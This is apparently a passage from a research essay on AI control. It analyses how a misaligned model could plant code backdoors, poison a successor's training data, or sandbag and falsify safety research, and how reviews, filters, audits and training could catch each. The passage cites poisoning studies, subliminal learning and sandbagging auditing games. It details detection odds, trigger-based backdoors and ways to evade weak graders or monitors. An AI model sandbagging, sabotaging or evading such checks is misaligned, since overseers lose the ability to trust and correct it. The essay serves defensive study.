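At those rates, most warnings would be false alarms if flaws were rare. Suppose an AI company accepts 10,000 changes a month and five of them contain planted flaws. The tool would flag four or all five of the flawed changes, along with about 120 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would concern planted flaws. In Qu's test, where roughly half of the changes introduced bugs, 98.7% of warnings were correct. The tool would still be valuable, since engineers could study about 125 changes closely instead of 10,000.

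A planted flaw might also be harder to catch. Qu's test contained only bugs that people had already found and documented, and the tool learned from bugs of the same kind. Qu warns that the tool may miss new kinds of bug, errors of logic and bugs that span several files. It has been tested only once, on one codebase, and the result was reported in a blog post. The closest evidence on deliberate flaws is the Redwood Research study described earlier, in which reviewers did not reliably catch sabotage in research code.

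### Why review suits this threat better than training

This threat produces very few examples to train on. If a model plants three backdoors a year, and reviewers examine every change but recognise only a quarter of the backdoors, they will need about 13 years to collect ten examples.

Developers have plenty of examples of accidental vulnerabilities to train against. This training should make the model's code more secure, which would make a backdoor harder to pass off as an honest mistake. But it might not change a model that already knows how to write secure code and on rare occasions deliberately inserts a vulnerability.

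Review before release fits the threat better, because important code can usually wait several days. Anthropic already reviews security-relevant code much more systematically than early-stage research code. In its pilot report, the company also took moderate reassurance from limiting and monitoring traffic to the internet and between its computer clusters. These controls could restrict what an intruder can do with a backdoor that reviewers missed.

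Anthropic argued that catching even a fairly low percentage of attempts would probably prevent a catastrophe, since a few clear cases could lead the company to withdraw or heavily modify the model. The percentage needed depends on the number of attempts. If reviewers catch 10% of planted flaws, they have a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22, but only a 27% chance of catching at least one of three. Reviewers therefore need to catch considerably more than 10% when a threat may require only a few flaws.

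### Checking old code again

Reviewers can still catch a flaw they missed, as long as nobody exploits it first. Suppose the first review misses 60% of planted flaws, and each year a stronger tool finds half of those that remain. Then 30% of the planted flaws are left after one year and 15% after two. The tools would find fewer if they tended to miss the same kinds of flaws as earlier ones.

Qu gives an example of a later tool flagging a bug in old code. A programmer introduced the bug into the Linux kernel in 2006 while fixing another one, and nobody fixed it until 2025. Qu's tool rated the 2006 change as high-risk, with a score of 72%. Qu chose this case after the fact, so it doesn't show how many old bugs the tool would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

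The wider evidence on new tools is mixed. Qu thinks better automated testing probably explains much of the faster detection of kernel bugs. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the introduction of fuzzers, which test software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs, didn't significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities.

A new model that can find old backdoors for the company can also find them for its own use. The company should therefore search its code again before giving a new model broad access, and it shouldn't rely on that model alone for the search.

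When a search finds a vulnerability, the first fix may not be enough. In one case Qu describes, a kernel developer fixed a suspected flaw in 2024, and a security researcher found a way around the fix a year later.

### Changes that are dangerous only together

Flaws that arise only from a combination of code changes are hard to count and to catch. In a building with two locked doors in a row, one caretaker might leave the inner door open because the outer one is always locked, and another might later unlock the outer door because there is a second door behind it. It is unclear whether this counts as one bad action or two.

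The actions in the xz backdoor are also hard to count. In June 2023, eight months before the attack, Collin accepted a change from another contributor that made the software faster, and the backdoor later depended on that change. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that the change could have been innocent by itself, although the contributor reappeared in 2024 to promote the backdoored version. Depending on what counts as an action, the attack took one decision, two bad releases, or a series of changes over many months.

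Ordinary vulnerabilities often have several contributing changes too, though estimates of the number differ. Iannone and colleagues report an average of at least four. They identified the changes with an automated method, but only 68% of the matches they checked by hand were correct. Applying that rate to all the matches would give about three per vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues collected hand-compiled records for 1,171 vulnerabilities, which list about 1.5 contributing changes each. The people who compiled them may have listed only the most important changes.

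When choosing a defence, counting a reviewer's chances to recognise the problem is more useful than counting actions. If a vulnerability takes two code changes and reviewers see each in isolation, they may have no chance to recognise it. If they read the second change together with the code it affects, they have one good chance, before the vulnerability exists. The response window starts only with the second change, because until then there is nothing to exploit.

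Reviewers should therefore examine the finished product as well as the individual changes. According to a Red Hat notice quoted by TechTarget, the code that activated the xz backdoor was missing from the public repository and present only in the packages that users downloaded.

### How two assessments rated the threat

Anthropic rated code backdoors low in frequency and high in complexity because a useful backdoor has to meet several conditions at once. It has to make an attack much easier than the code's accidental flaws already do, and later models have to find it much more easily than the company's engineers would. Those models also can't be vastly more capable than the engineers, because then they could probably break in without the backdoor. Anthropic thought meeting all these conditions would take significant strategic thinking, many attempts, or both, as well as the skill to avoid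 raising alarms.

The low frequency rating seems to conflict with the mention of many attempts. A model good enough to succeed on its first attempt would need few bad actions, while a weaker one would need more and give reviewers more chances to catch it. The number of actions this threat requires therefore probably falls as models improve.

Opus 4 seemed to lack the subtlety to insert vulnerabilities unnoticed. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a harmless task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing the second. When allowed to write out its reasoning, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic cautioned that it might not have brought out the model's full ability, and the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

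Barrett and colleagues were less reassured by the difficulty of the task. They examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. One route to harm they considered was through the code that Google DeepMind uses Gemini to write and review, which includes the software that monitors models and tests their safety. A misaligned model could slightly weaken those tools during routine work, and a more capable successor could later pass a test or avoid a monitor that would otherwise have stopped it.

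The reviewers rated this route's plausibility as low to moderate but rising. They rated detection as moderately difficult and thought that harm could take months or years to occur, because weakened safeguards matter only once a later model faces them. They thought the model wouldn't need exceptional stealth, because code review was designed to catch human mistakes and attackers, and fairly ordinary flaws could get through if AI writes so much code that people can examine each change only briefly.

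These ratings are the judgement of six outsiders who had limited contact with Google DeepMind and didn't know the details of its oversight of its models. They also concern a more diffuse form of the threat than Anthropic's. If each change weakens a safety test by only a few percentage points, the model may need to make many changes, which makes random audits and training more useful. A single backdoor in the code that controls access to the weights gives reviewers far fewer chances to catch the model, so a company that can't examine everything closely should examine that code first.

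## Poisoning the training data of a successor model

A behaviour that a model has learned from poisoned training data is harder to remove than a backdoor in an ordinary program, because it is spread across billions of weights instead of written in lines of code that an engineer can delete. The developer can remove it most easily before training begins, while it exists only as text that people can read.

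### How a model could shape its successor

Developers first pre-train a large model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. They then post-train it on smaller sets of examples and graded attempts to shape how it behaves. An existing model can write or edit data for either stage. If that model is misaligned, it could add examples that teach its successor a goal it has chosen, or a behavioural backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, such as when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

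Outsiders can also try to poison training data by planting text on the web, but they can't control whether it survives the developer's filters. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suspect that this data is also vetted less strictly. They doubt that current models are capable enough to tamper with a successor's training on their own initiative, but think models may soon be. A model that writes post-training data as part of its job would already have inside access.

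A small dataset can greatly change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix alignment failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and brought the model's alignment scores close to those of Anthropic's production models. Sonnet 5 was doing what Anthropic had asked, and nothing suggests that it planted anything, but the experiment is some evidence that a weaker model could influence a stronger one. Reassuringly, one person could read 2,000 short examples in about a week.

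### One bad batch and plenty of time

Most threats that need only a few actions also leave little time to respond, but data poisoning may be an exception. A commenter on Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood Research argued that a catastrophic action doesn't always have to be blocked immediately. A single batch of data might make the next generation of models misaligned, but the agent that wrote it can keep working while reviewers examine the batch, as long as the training run doesn't start until they finish. Shlegeris's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* also treats poisoning as the best candidate for a catastrophe that takes few actions.

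Anthropic took a different view of the number of actions. In its 2025 pilot, it rated the pathway moderate in both frequency and complexity, because the model would have to satisfy three demands that pull against each other:

- It has to add enough poisoned data to change the successor's goals in at least some circumstances.
- Each example has to be subtle enough not to be clear evidence of sabotage.
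- The total amount of suspicious-looking data has to stay small enough not to prompt an investigation.

Anthropic thought poisoning a successor's training data would take far more data than a model can produce in one session. So a single lapse would not be enough, unless the model also tampered with other systems inside the company.

These views count different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model writes 10,000 training documents a day and makes 250 of them harmful. That could be a single decision, carried out within an hour, but each harmful document gives a reader a separate chance to notice something wrong.

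Whether there is plenty of time to check the data depends on how the company works. A batch for a big pre-training run may wait for weeks. But in the experiment with Sonnet 5, the model tried 50 solutions in 60 hours, which is one every 72 minutes if it tried them one after another. When a model writes data and trains on it in the same afternoon, people have to do most of their checking afterwards, on the trained model.

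### What it costs to undo the harm

| | Before the training run | After training, before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What staff can examine** | The data | The data and the model | The data, the model and records of its use |
| **What they must undo** | The bad batch | The training that used it | The model's deployment and whatever the model has done |
| **Reversibility** | Complete and cheap | Complete but expensive, if the model has done no real work | Partial |

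If a company finds poisoned data before the training run, it loses only the price of the data and the time to replace it, but it has to know which data to throw away. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records of where all training data came from. A company with these records that finds one poisoned document can discard everything the same model wrote. Otherwise, staff have to find the remaining bad documents one by one.

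The cost of retraining depends mostly on which stage of training the bad data entered. For example, pre-training might take three months and cost £200 million, while post-training might take two weeks and cost £5 million. If the poison was in the post-training data, the company can go back to the copy of the model it saved at the end of pre-training and repeat only the two weeks of post-training. The company may have to repeat most of the three months if the poison was in the pre-training data. Developers save copies throughout a run, but if the bad documents were scattered evenly through the data, only the earliest copies predate them.

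The boundary between the last two columns is also less clear than it looks. AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it, so a poisoned successor could be writing code and running experiments months before its public release. The response window closes when the successor first does something irreversible, such as copying its weights out of the company's systems, and this could happen before the release.

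### How many documents are enough

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

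The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The same pattern appeared in post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a certain phrase. Whether this worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

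This is good evidence that a simple backdoor requires few documents, but much weaker evidence about the threat that worries Anthropic, in which the successor pursues a misaligned goal under certain predictable circumstances. Writing gibberish on cue takes no planning, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour would need more data. Banerjee and Aarne similarly consider basic backdoors technically feasible already, but say that what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty would require a model that can scheme on someone else's behalf. They don't think current models can do this, and they doubt that poisoned pre-training data is precise enough to instil such a loyalty.

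A basic backdoor could still be very harmful in a capable model. A coding agent doesn't need long-term goals to write insecure code whenever it recognises a particular company's software. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards, so the finding that size doesn't matter may not hold for models many times larger.

### Searching a million documents

Suppose 250 of a company's million training documents are poisoned. If reviewers read 1,000 at random, they have a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. For a 95% chance, they have to read about 12,000. At a minute each, this takes 200 hours, or a working week for five people, which is a small cost for a company about to spend millions on a training run.

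These figures hold only if readers recognise every poisoned document they see. That is realistic for gibberish, but not for plausible code with a subtle flaw. If readers recognise only a quarter of the poisoned documents they see, they need to read about 48,000 documents in total.

An automated filter can make the search much easier. If it flags 10,000 of the million documents, including half of the poisoned ones, the same readers need to read only about 950 flagged documents for a 95% chance of recognising a poisoned one. But the filter may miss all the poisoned documents, so it makes sense to read some unflagged ones too.

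Poisoned documents get harder to find as the dataset grows, because their number stays the same. If the clean documents in the study were about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 155 million documents. Readers would then need to check a random sample of about 1.9 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, which would take one person about 15 years. Random reading is therefore a sensible check on post-training data but impractical for pre-training data, where a company has to rely on filters and on records of which text its own models wrote.

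In 2025, Anthropic ran automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff regularly spot-checked the data by hand. It expected to catch most attempts to add blatantly harmful examples to post-training data, as well as attempts to add large amounts of suspicious data to pre-training or post-training data. Neither expectation covers an attempt to add a few hundred documents that are not blatantly harmful. Anthropic did not think these checks were enough to rule out the threat, and its April 2026 update downgraded monitoring on this pathway from a moderate reassurance to a weak one.

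### When the data looks harmless

The hardest data to check would be data with nothing wrong that a reader can find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A teacher model with a trait, such as a love of cats, continues lists of numbers. The researchers remove everything except the numbers from its output and train a student model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

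Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, that is, to start from the same weights. An intuitive explanation is that whatever makes the teacher love cats also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to match those numbers by changing in a similar way, which makes it love cats too. In a student with different starting weights, the change that best matches the numbers may not have that effect.

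Models that a developer builds from the same pre-trained base meet this condition because they share a starting point, but a successor pre-trained from scratch does not. Anthropic called the shared starting point a "delicate assumption" in its pilot. It also expected ordinary training on clean data to largely outweigh any poison too subtle to detect, so it did not expect such poison to cause acute harm.

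Several studies have since tested the condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that differed in specific ways. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, and measured how large the gain was among them.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
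|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually far weaker without one. There were exceptions, including one student with different starting weights that gained 61 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another Qwen model named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the gap to models' internal representations of a trait, which are partly specific to each model.

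Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even between identical models. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also depended heavily on context. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when its standing instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% when they were missing, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. The disagreement is unresolved, and a preference for wolves is very different from a hidden goal.

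Poison in ordinary text may be a bigger concern than poison in numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that subtle poison can survive inspection of the data and affect unrelated models. This casts some doubt on Greenblatt's view that generating training data is relatively easy to check. The poison's strength depended on its share of the dataset rather than on a fixed number of examples.

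Because the share of poisoned examples matters, a developer could also protect itself by limiting how much of a dataset any one model writes. Copies of the same model would have to count as one. If subtle poison had to make up a tenth of a dataset of a million examples, the model would need to write 100,000 bad ones, which makes the threat diffuse. The limit would do little against a blatant backdoor that needs only 250 documents, but readers and filters are much more likely to spot those documents.

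### Examining the trained model

Once training is over, staff can test the successor model as well as its data. The model that planted the poison did not know exactly which tests its successor would face. Anthropic expected those tests to improve, and mentioned model diffing, which compares the internal workings of two models to find what changed, and training data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. But in the pilot, Anthropic counted future improvements as only a weak reassurance. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced another approach, an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it picked up in fine-tuning.

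Ordinary tests of behaviour can easily miss a backdoor, because the model behaves well until a prompt contains the trigger. If one prompt in ten million contains it, a test with 100,000 typical prompts has only a 1% chance of including the trigger. If the deployed model then receives 50 million prompts a day, the backdoor will activate about five times a day, and perhaps nobody will recognise what happened. In February 2026, NDTV quoted Anthropic as expecting backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

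### Why further training may not remove a planted behaviour

Later training may not overwrite the poison, because training corrects the behaviour that a model displays on the training examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the model never displays the planted behaviour, graders never penalise it, and the update doesn't specifically target the weights responsible. A successor with a hidden goal might also behave well throughout training to avoid being changed.

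Further training for other purposes can still erode a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on a model with 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained to switch from English to German when a certain phrase appeared. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at speeds that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. They had too few cases to explain the differences.

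They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In one earlier study, backdoors that made models write gibberish survived two common kinds of post-training, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those backdoors were planted after pre-training.

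Staff who know the trigger phrase can train against it by showing the model the phrase together with the correct response. If they don't know it, extra training that appears to work is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a phrase nobody has tried may still activate it. Returning to a snapshot from before the poisoning and training again on clean data takes more compute, but it avoids this uncertainty.

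### A poisoned model in use

A company can usually withdraw a released model within hours, but it can't withdraw what the model has already produced. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with an invented scenario set in 2028, in which foreign spies poison a widely used coding agent. The developer discovers the problem nine months after release. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, so every system updated in those nine months is suspect, and governments and companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell the safe code from the rest. The scenario is deliberately extreme, but any company that had relied on a poisoned model's work would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

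A poisoned model may also have written training data for the next one. Something similar has happened by accident, with a harmless trait. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins unusually often. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but did not find it especially alarming.

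The company eventually traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward that happened to favour metaphors about such creatures, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality. According to OpenAI, developers then reused some of the model's answers as training data, which reinforced the habit.

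OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after it first noticed the goblins. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the model's training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. When staff tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they noticed the habit immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

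Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, but tracing them to their source still took months. A hidden goal would leave no such keyword, and staff might not notice anything odd. It would probably also be harder to fix. An instruction can suppress a verbal habit, but a model hiding a goal could follow the instruction in tests and ignore it elsewhere.

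## Deliberately poor or falsified research

A company can delete poisoned training data once it finds it, but bad research is harder to undo because it affects what people believe and decide. A misaligned model doing research could cause this harm through a long run of mediocre work or a few false results.

### Many small failures or a few decisive ones

In diffuse sandbagging, the model does slightly worse than it could on many tasks. It might write slow or buggy code, recommend an unpromising idea, or misdiagnose a bug for an engineer. Each failure looks like an ordinary mistake. In targeted sabotage, the model falsifies a few experiments or evaluations that important decisions depend on.

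For example, a company might ask an AI to test a filter that blocks requests for help with building weapons. A sandbagging model would write weaker test attacks than it could, week after week, so the company would be slow to learn where the filter fails. A model attempting targeted sabotage might work honestly until the final test and then falsify the result. The company would release the filter believing that 2% of attacks get through, when the true figure is 8%.

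| | Diffuse sandbagging | Targeted sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of actions** | Hundreds or thousands, each minor | A few, each with a large effect |
| **Detection latency** | Weeks to months, because staff need many results to see a pattern | About a day if monitors recognise the tampering in the logs; otherwise until someone repeats the experiment |
| **Reversibility** | Staff can redo the work but can't recover the time | Staff can correct the result cheaply until the company acts on it |

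The response window for targeted sabotage closes when the company takes an irreversible action based on the false result. Diffuse sandbagging has no such cutoff, because the company permanently loses a little time every week the sandbagging continues.

### Anthropic's opposite ratings

Anthropic's 2025 pilot rated diffuse sandbagging high in frequency and low in complexity, and gave the other form the opposite ratings. A sandbagging model only has to take easy opportunities to look inept, but to do serious damage it has to take them very often while keeping its safety research from looking dramatically worse than its other work.

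Targeted sabotage is harder because research teams already work to catch honest mistakes. Anthropic tries not to rely heavily on any one experiment, and the more it relies on a finding, the more ways it investigates that finding. A saboteur would have to find a very important experiment that nobody is likely to check, and then do as much damage as possible with it.

The reasons for expecting low risk were also nearly opposite. For diffuse sandbagging, Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that Opus 4 had no consistent goal that would make it underperform so often. It relied little on monitoring, because a model may be able to do an easy task slightly badly without writing out a plan, which would leave nothing in its reasoning text for a monitor to find.

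Anthropic was less sure that the model would never attempt targeted sabotage, since an unusual situation might provoke a single lapse. But the tampering would be fairly clear misconduct to anyone who saw it. The person working with the model might notice it, or an automated review of the logs or a review of the code changes might catch it. As with code backdoors, Anthropic thought catching a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, in this case because staff would then search for similar ones.

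That argument works best for code. Anthropic expected its monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. A model can give a misleading interpretation without altering a file or running a strange command, so a reviewer has to know the subject well enough to see that the conclusion doesn't follow from the data.

### Would sandbagging still only triple the time?

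In 2025, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, so a two-month experiment would probably take no more than six months. It reasoned that people frequently took part in every critical stage of the research and reviewed the work. It expected this human involvement to provide less reassurance as automated safety research developed.

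By April 2026, Anthropic had changed "triple" to "quadruple" and restricted the claim to projects that are at least one staff member's main priority. For those projects, it thought sandbagging was unlikely to lead to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about the whole project.

The restriction probably matters more than the change in the number. It excludes projects that agents run while a busy researcher checks in occasionally, and such projects will probably become more common as models improve.

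Small failures also do more damage when people check less often. In a 20-step project where one uncorrected failure ruins the result, a model that completes each step with 95% reliability has a 36% chance of success. If it lets its reliability slip to 92%, that chance falls to 19%, so the company needs almost twice as many attempts for each success. A researcher who checked every step could correct most of the failures, and the same slip would do much less damage.

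Newer models can replace more of that human attention. thezvi reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, compared with the 62.8% for Model 2 mentioned earlier. These scores can't be converted into a new estimate of the delay because they don't measure the share of research that a model does. But the April estimate applies to a weaker model and to well-supervised projects, so it probably understates the possible delay in the company's more automated work.

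In February 2026, Anthropic made the related claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this. METR was not assessing sandbagging, but both claims depend on how much research a model can do without help.

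### How many tasks it takes to notice a small decline

One poor piece of work is very weak evidence of sandbagging. Suppose an honest model fails 30% of its research tasks and a sandbagging model fails 35%. The sandbagging model is then only about 1.17 times as likely to fail a given task. An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance the model was sandbagging should raise that to about 11.5% after seeing one failure.

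The auditor has to look at many results together. Let p₀ be the expected success rate and p₁ the actual one. The number of tasks she needs is approximately

n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the model is honest (a one-sided 5% test). The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing the decline if it is real (80% power). The auditor needs about 534 tasks to tell 65% from an expected 70%.

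| Actual success rate, when staff expect 70% | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35 |
| 60% | 136 |
| 65% | 534 |
| 68% | About 3,300 |
| 69% | About 13,000 |

Halving the decline roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. To detect a five-point decline, an auditor would need 534 graded tasks, which would take 27 days at 20 tasks a day. About 27 of those tasks would have failed because of the decline. If she ran a separate test every month on an honest model, she would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

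The calculation assumes she knows the expected rate, but she usually has to estimate it. If she estimates it from an earlier set of comparable tasks, she needs about 1,084 tasks in each set. The estimate works only if the earlier work was honest and no easier than the new work.

More data doesn't help if nobody knows how well an honest model should do. If an honest model's success rate could be anywhere from 65% to 75%, a measured rate of 65% is consistent with honest work, however many tasks the auditor has graded. This problem is worst with a new model, because the company has never seen it at its best.

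Anthropic argued that rare, mild sandbagging may go unnoticed but does little harm, while frequent, severe sandbagging would be obvious to researchers who pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. This argument is plausible for familiar tasks but less convincing for new kinds of research, where staff have no good idea of how long a task should take.

### Why training suits diffuse sandbagging

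An auditor's hardest task is deciding whether a failure was deliberate. Training doesn't require this judgment, because a grader only has to recognise that one attempt is better than another. If she scores the better attempt higher, the update makes the model slightly more likely to work that way, whatever caused the difference.

She also has plenty of work to grade, since a 2% sample of a model's 10,000 monthly tasks is 200 tasks. If sandbagging adds five percentage points to the failure rate, about ten of those 200 will be deliberate failures. She can't tell which ten, but she can penalise all poor work, including unintentional failures. This is the low-stakes situation described earlier, as long as retraining happens before the small losses add up.

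Researchers test this defence by deliberately giving a model a hidden ability and then trying to recover it. In an early example, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to copy a stronger model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weaker model's answers otherwise. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the models had to learn the exact phrase. The researchers could then use the right password to measure how much ability a model was hiding.

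Reinforcement learning, which favours a model's higher-scoring attempts during training, largely recovered the hidden ability. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a similar result. The company trained a model to hide its ability in a test for dangerous capabilities, and the model's performance fell to 36.1% of normal. After safety training that taught it not to hold back, performance rose to 95.6%.

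These results were encouraging, but the models had learned a fixed habit of underperforming. A model that underperformed in pursuit of a goal might also try to keep the training from working.

### The UK auditing games

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at AISI, directly compared detection with training in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were. It could compare the models with a small model it knew to be honest.

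In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' work, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it judged Cedar, an actual sandbagger, to be the only model fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could use training. It trained a model on a single correct solution to one task, written by a stronger model, and then checked whether the trained model's score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the team now correctly identified it as a sandbagger. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

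| Model | What it did | Blue team's verdict without training | Blue team's verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | Wrong | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | Right | Wrong |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | Wrong | Right |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yew | Honest, and much weaker than it appeared | Wrong | Wrong |

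The blue team never had time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues trained it on them after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, so they think the team would probably have caught it with more time.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. One demonstration of the right task fully restored both sandbaggers' performance, but training sometimes also improved honest models. Baobab, an honest model, gained ten points on a science test, which the blue team mistook for evidence of sandbagging. Oak's 35-point gain was also misleading. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so the other 22 presumably came from ordinary learning.

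The Yew case shows the problem of not knowing how many mistakes to expect from a model. Yew was a copy of the small trusted model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it treated Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

The demonstration also had to come from the right kind of task. Training on one test improved Cedar on most of the others, because Cedar sandbagged broadly, but this didn't work against Oak, which sandbagged narrowly. So a company that trains a model on ordinary coding can't assume it has restored the model's full ability in safety research.

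Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the same kind of task as the evaluation, to remove any sandbagging. They caution that real sandbaggers may be harder to train than password-locked ones. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. The results can't give a reliable detection rate because there were ten models in all, including those in a practice game, and one blue team.

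### When the grader is weaker than the model

Much research has no answer key, so the company must rely on a grader's judgement. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) tests how well this works when the grader is a weaker AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did 16 machine-learning tasks, such as building a program to tell positive book reviews from negative ones. In some runs, the researchers told the model to do badly without making it obvious. Weaker models then read the work and rated its suspiciousness from 1 to 10, without seeing how well the finished program scored.

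After seeing one example of successful sandbagging, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could lower its results to the normal level of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without looking more suspicious than that model. The graders missed too many sandbagged runs to be useful detectors, although Anthropic thought people would have noticed the sabotage.

The same graders were more useful for ranking. When they picked the least suspicious of five attempts, they chose an honest one about 1.5 to 3 times as often as random choice. For example, if a fifth of the attempts were honest, they would pick an honest one 30–60% of the time. Training that favoured their choices would gradually discourage sandbagging, even though no single verdict was reliable.

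The results depended heavily on the grader. Developers often train a separate preference model to score answers as people would. The preference model used to train Claude 3 Sonnet gave honest work higher scores, but the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Anthropic concluded that the first had succeeded only by coincidence, and that developers would have to design graders deliberately to reward honest work. The company did not train any model on these scores, so the study estimates how strongly training would discourage sandbagging but does not show that training would eliminate it.

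Anthropic had Claude 3 Sonnet revise the sandbagged work, but the revisions didn't bring it up to the quality of an honest run by the stronger model, and often made it worse.

Anthropic was most concerned about a model that does its best on most tasks but performs like its predecessor whenever the task matters for safety and is hard to check. Graders would have no clear score to train the model against. Staff would see work no worse than what they were used to, and might conclude that the new model hadn't improved at that kind of research.

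Keeping this up would be difficult because the model would have to judge correctly which tasks people can't check and behave consistently across related ones. If it did well on one question and badly on a similar one, staff could compare the two. A company can make this comparison more informative by including problems that its researchers have already solved privately.

In April 2026, Anthropic saw its training as only weak reassurance against deliberately poor safety research. It trained its models on a wide range of coding and machine-learning tasks with checkable results, and thought the benefit probably carried over in part to experimental safety research, but it wasn't training directly for good performance there. Its models had improved at similar rates on safety and other tasks, which is mild evidence against selective sandbagging.

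The remaining gap may be tolerable. Redwood Research argues that AI developers don't strictly need untrusted models to do good work on the hardest-to-check questions, such as confusing conceptual problems. In its minimal plan, developers use easier-to-check safety research to build a more capable successor that they have reason to trust, and leave the remaining questions to it.

### Models that hold back during training

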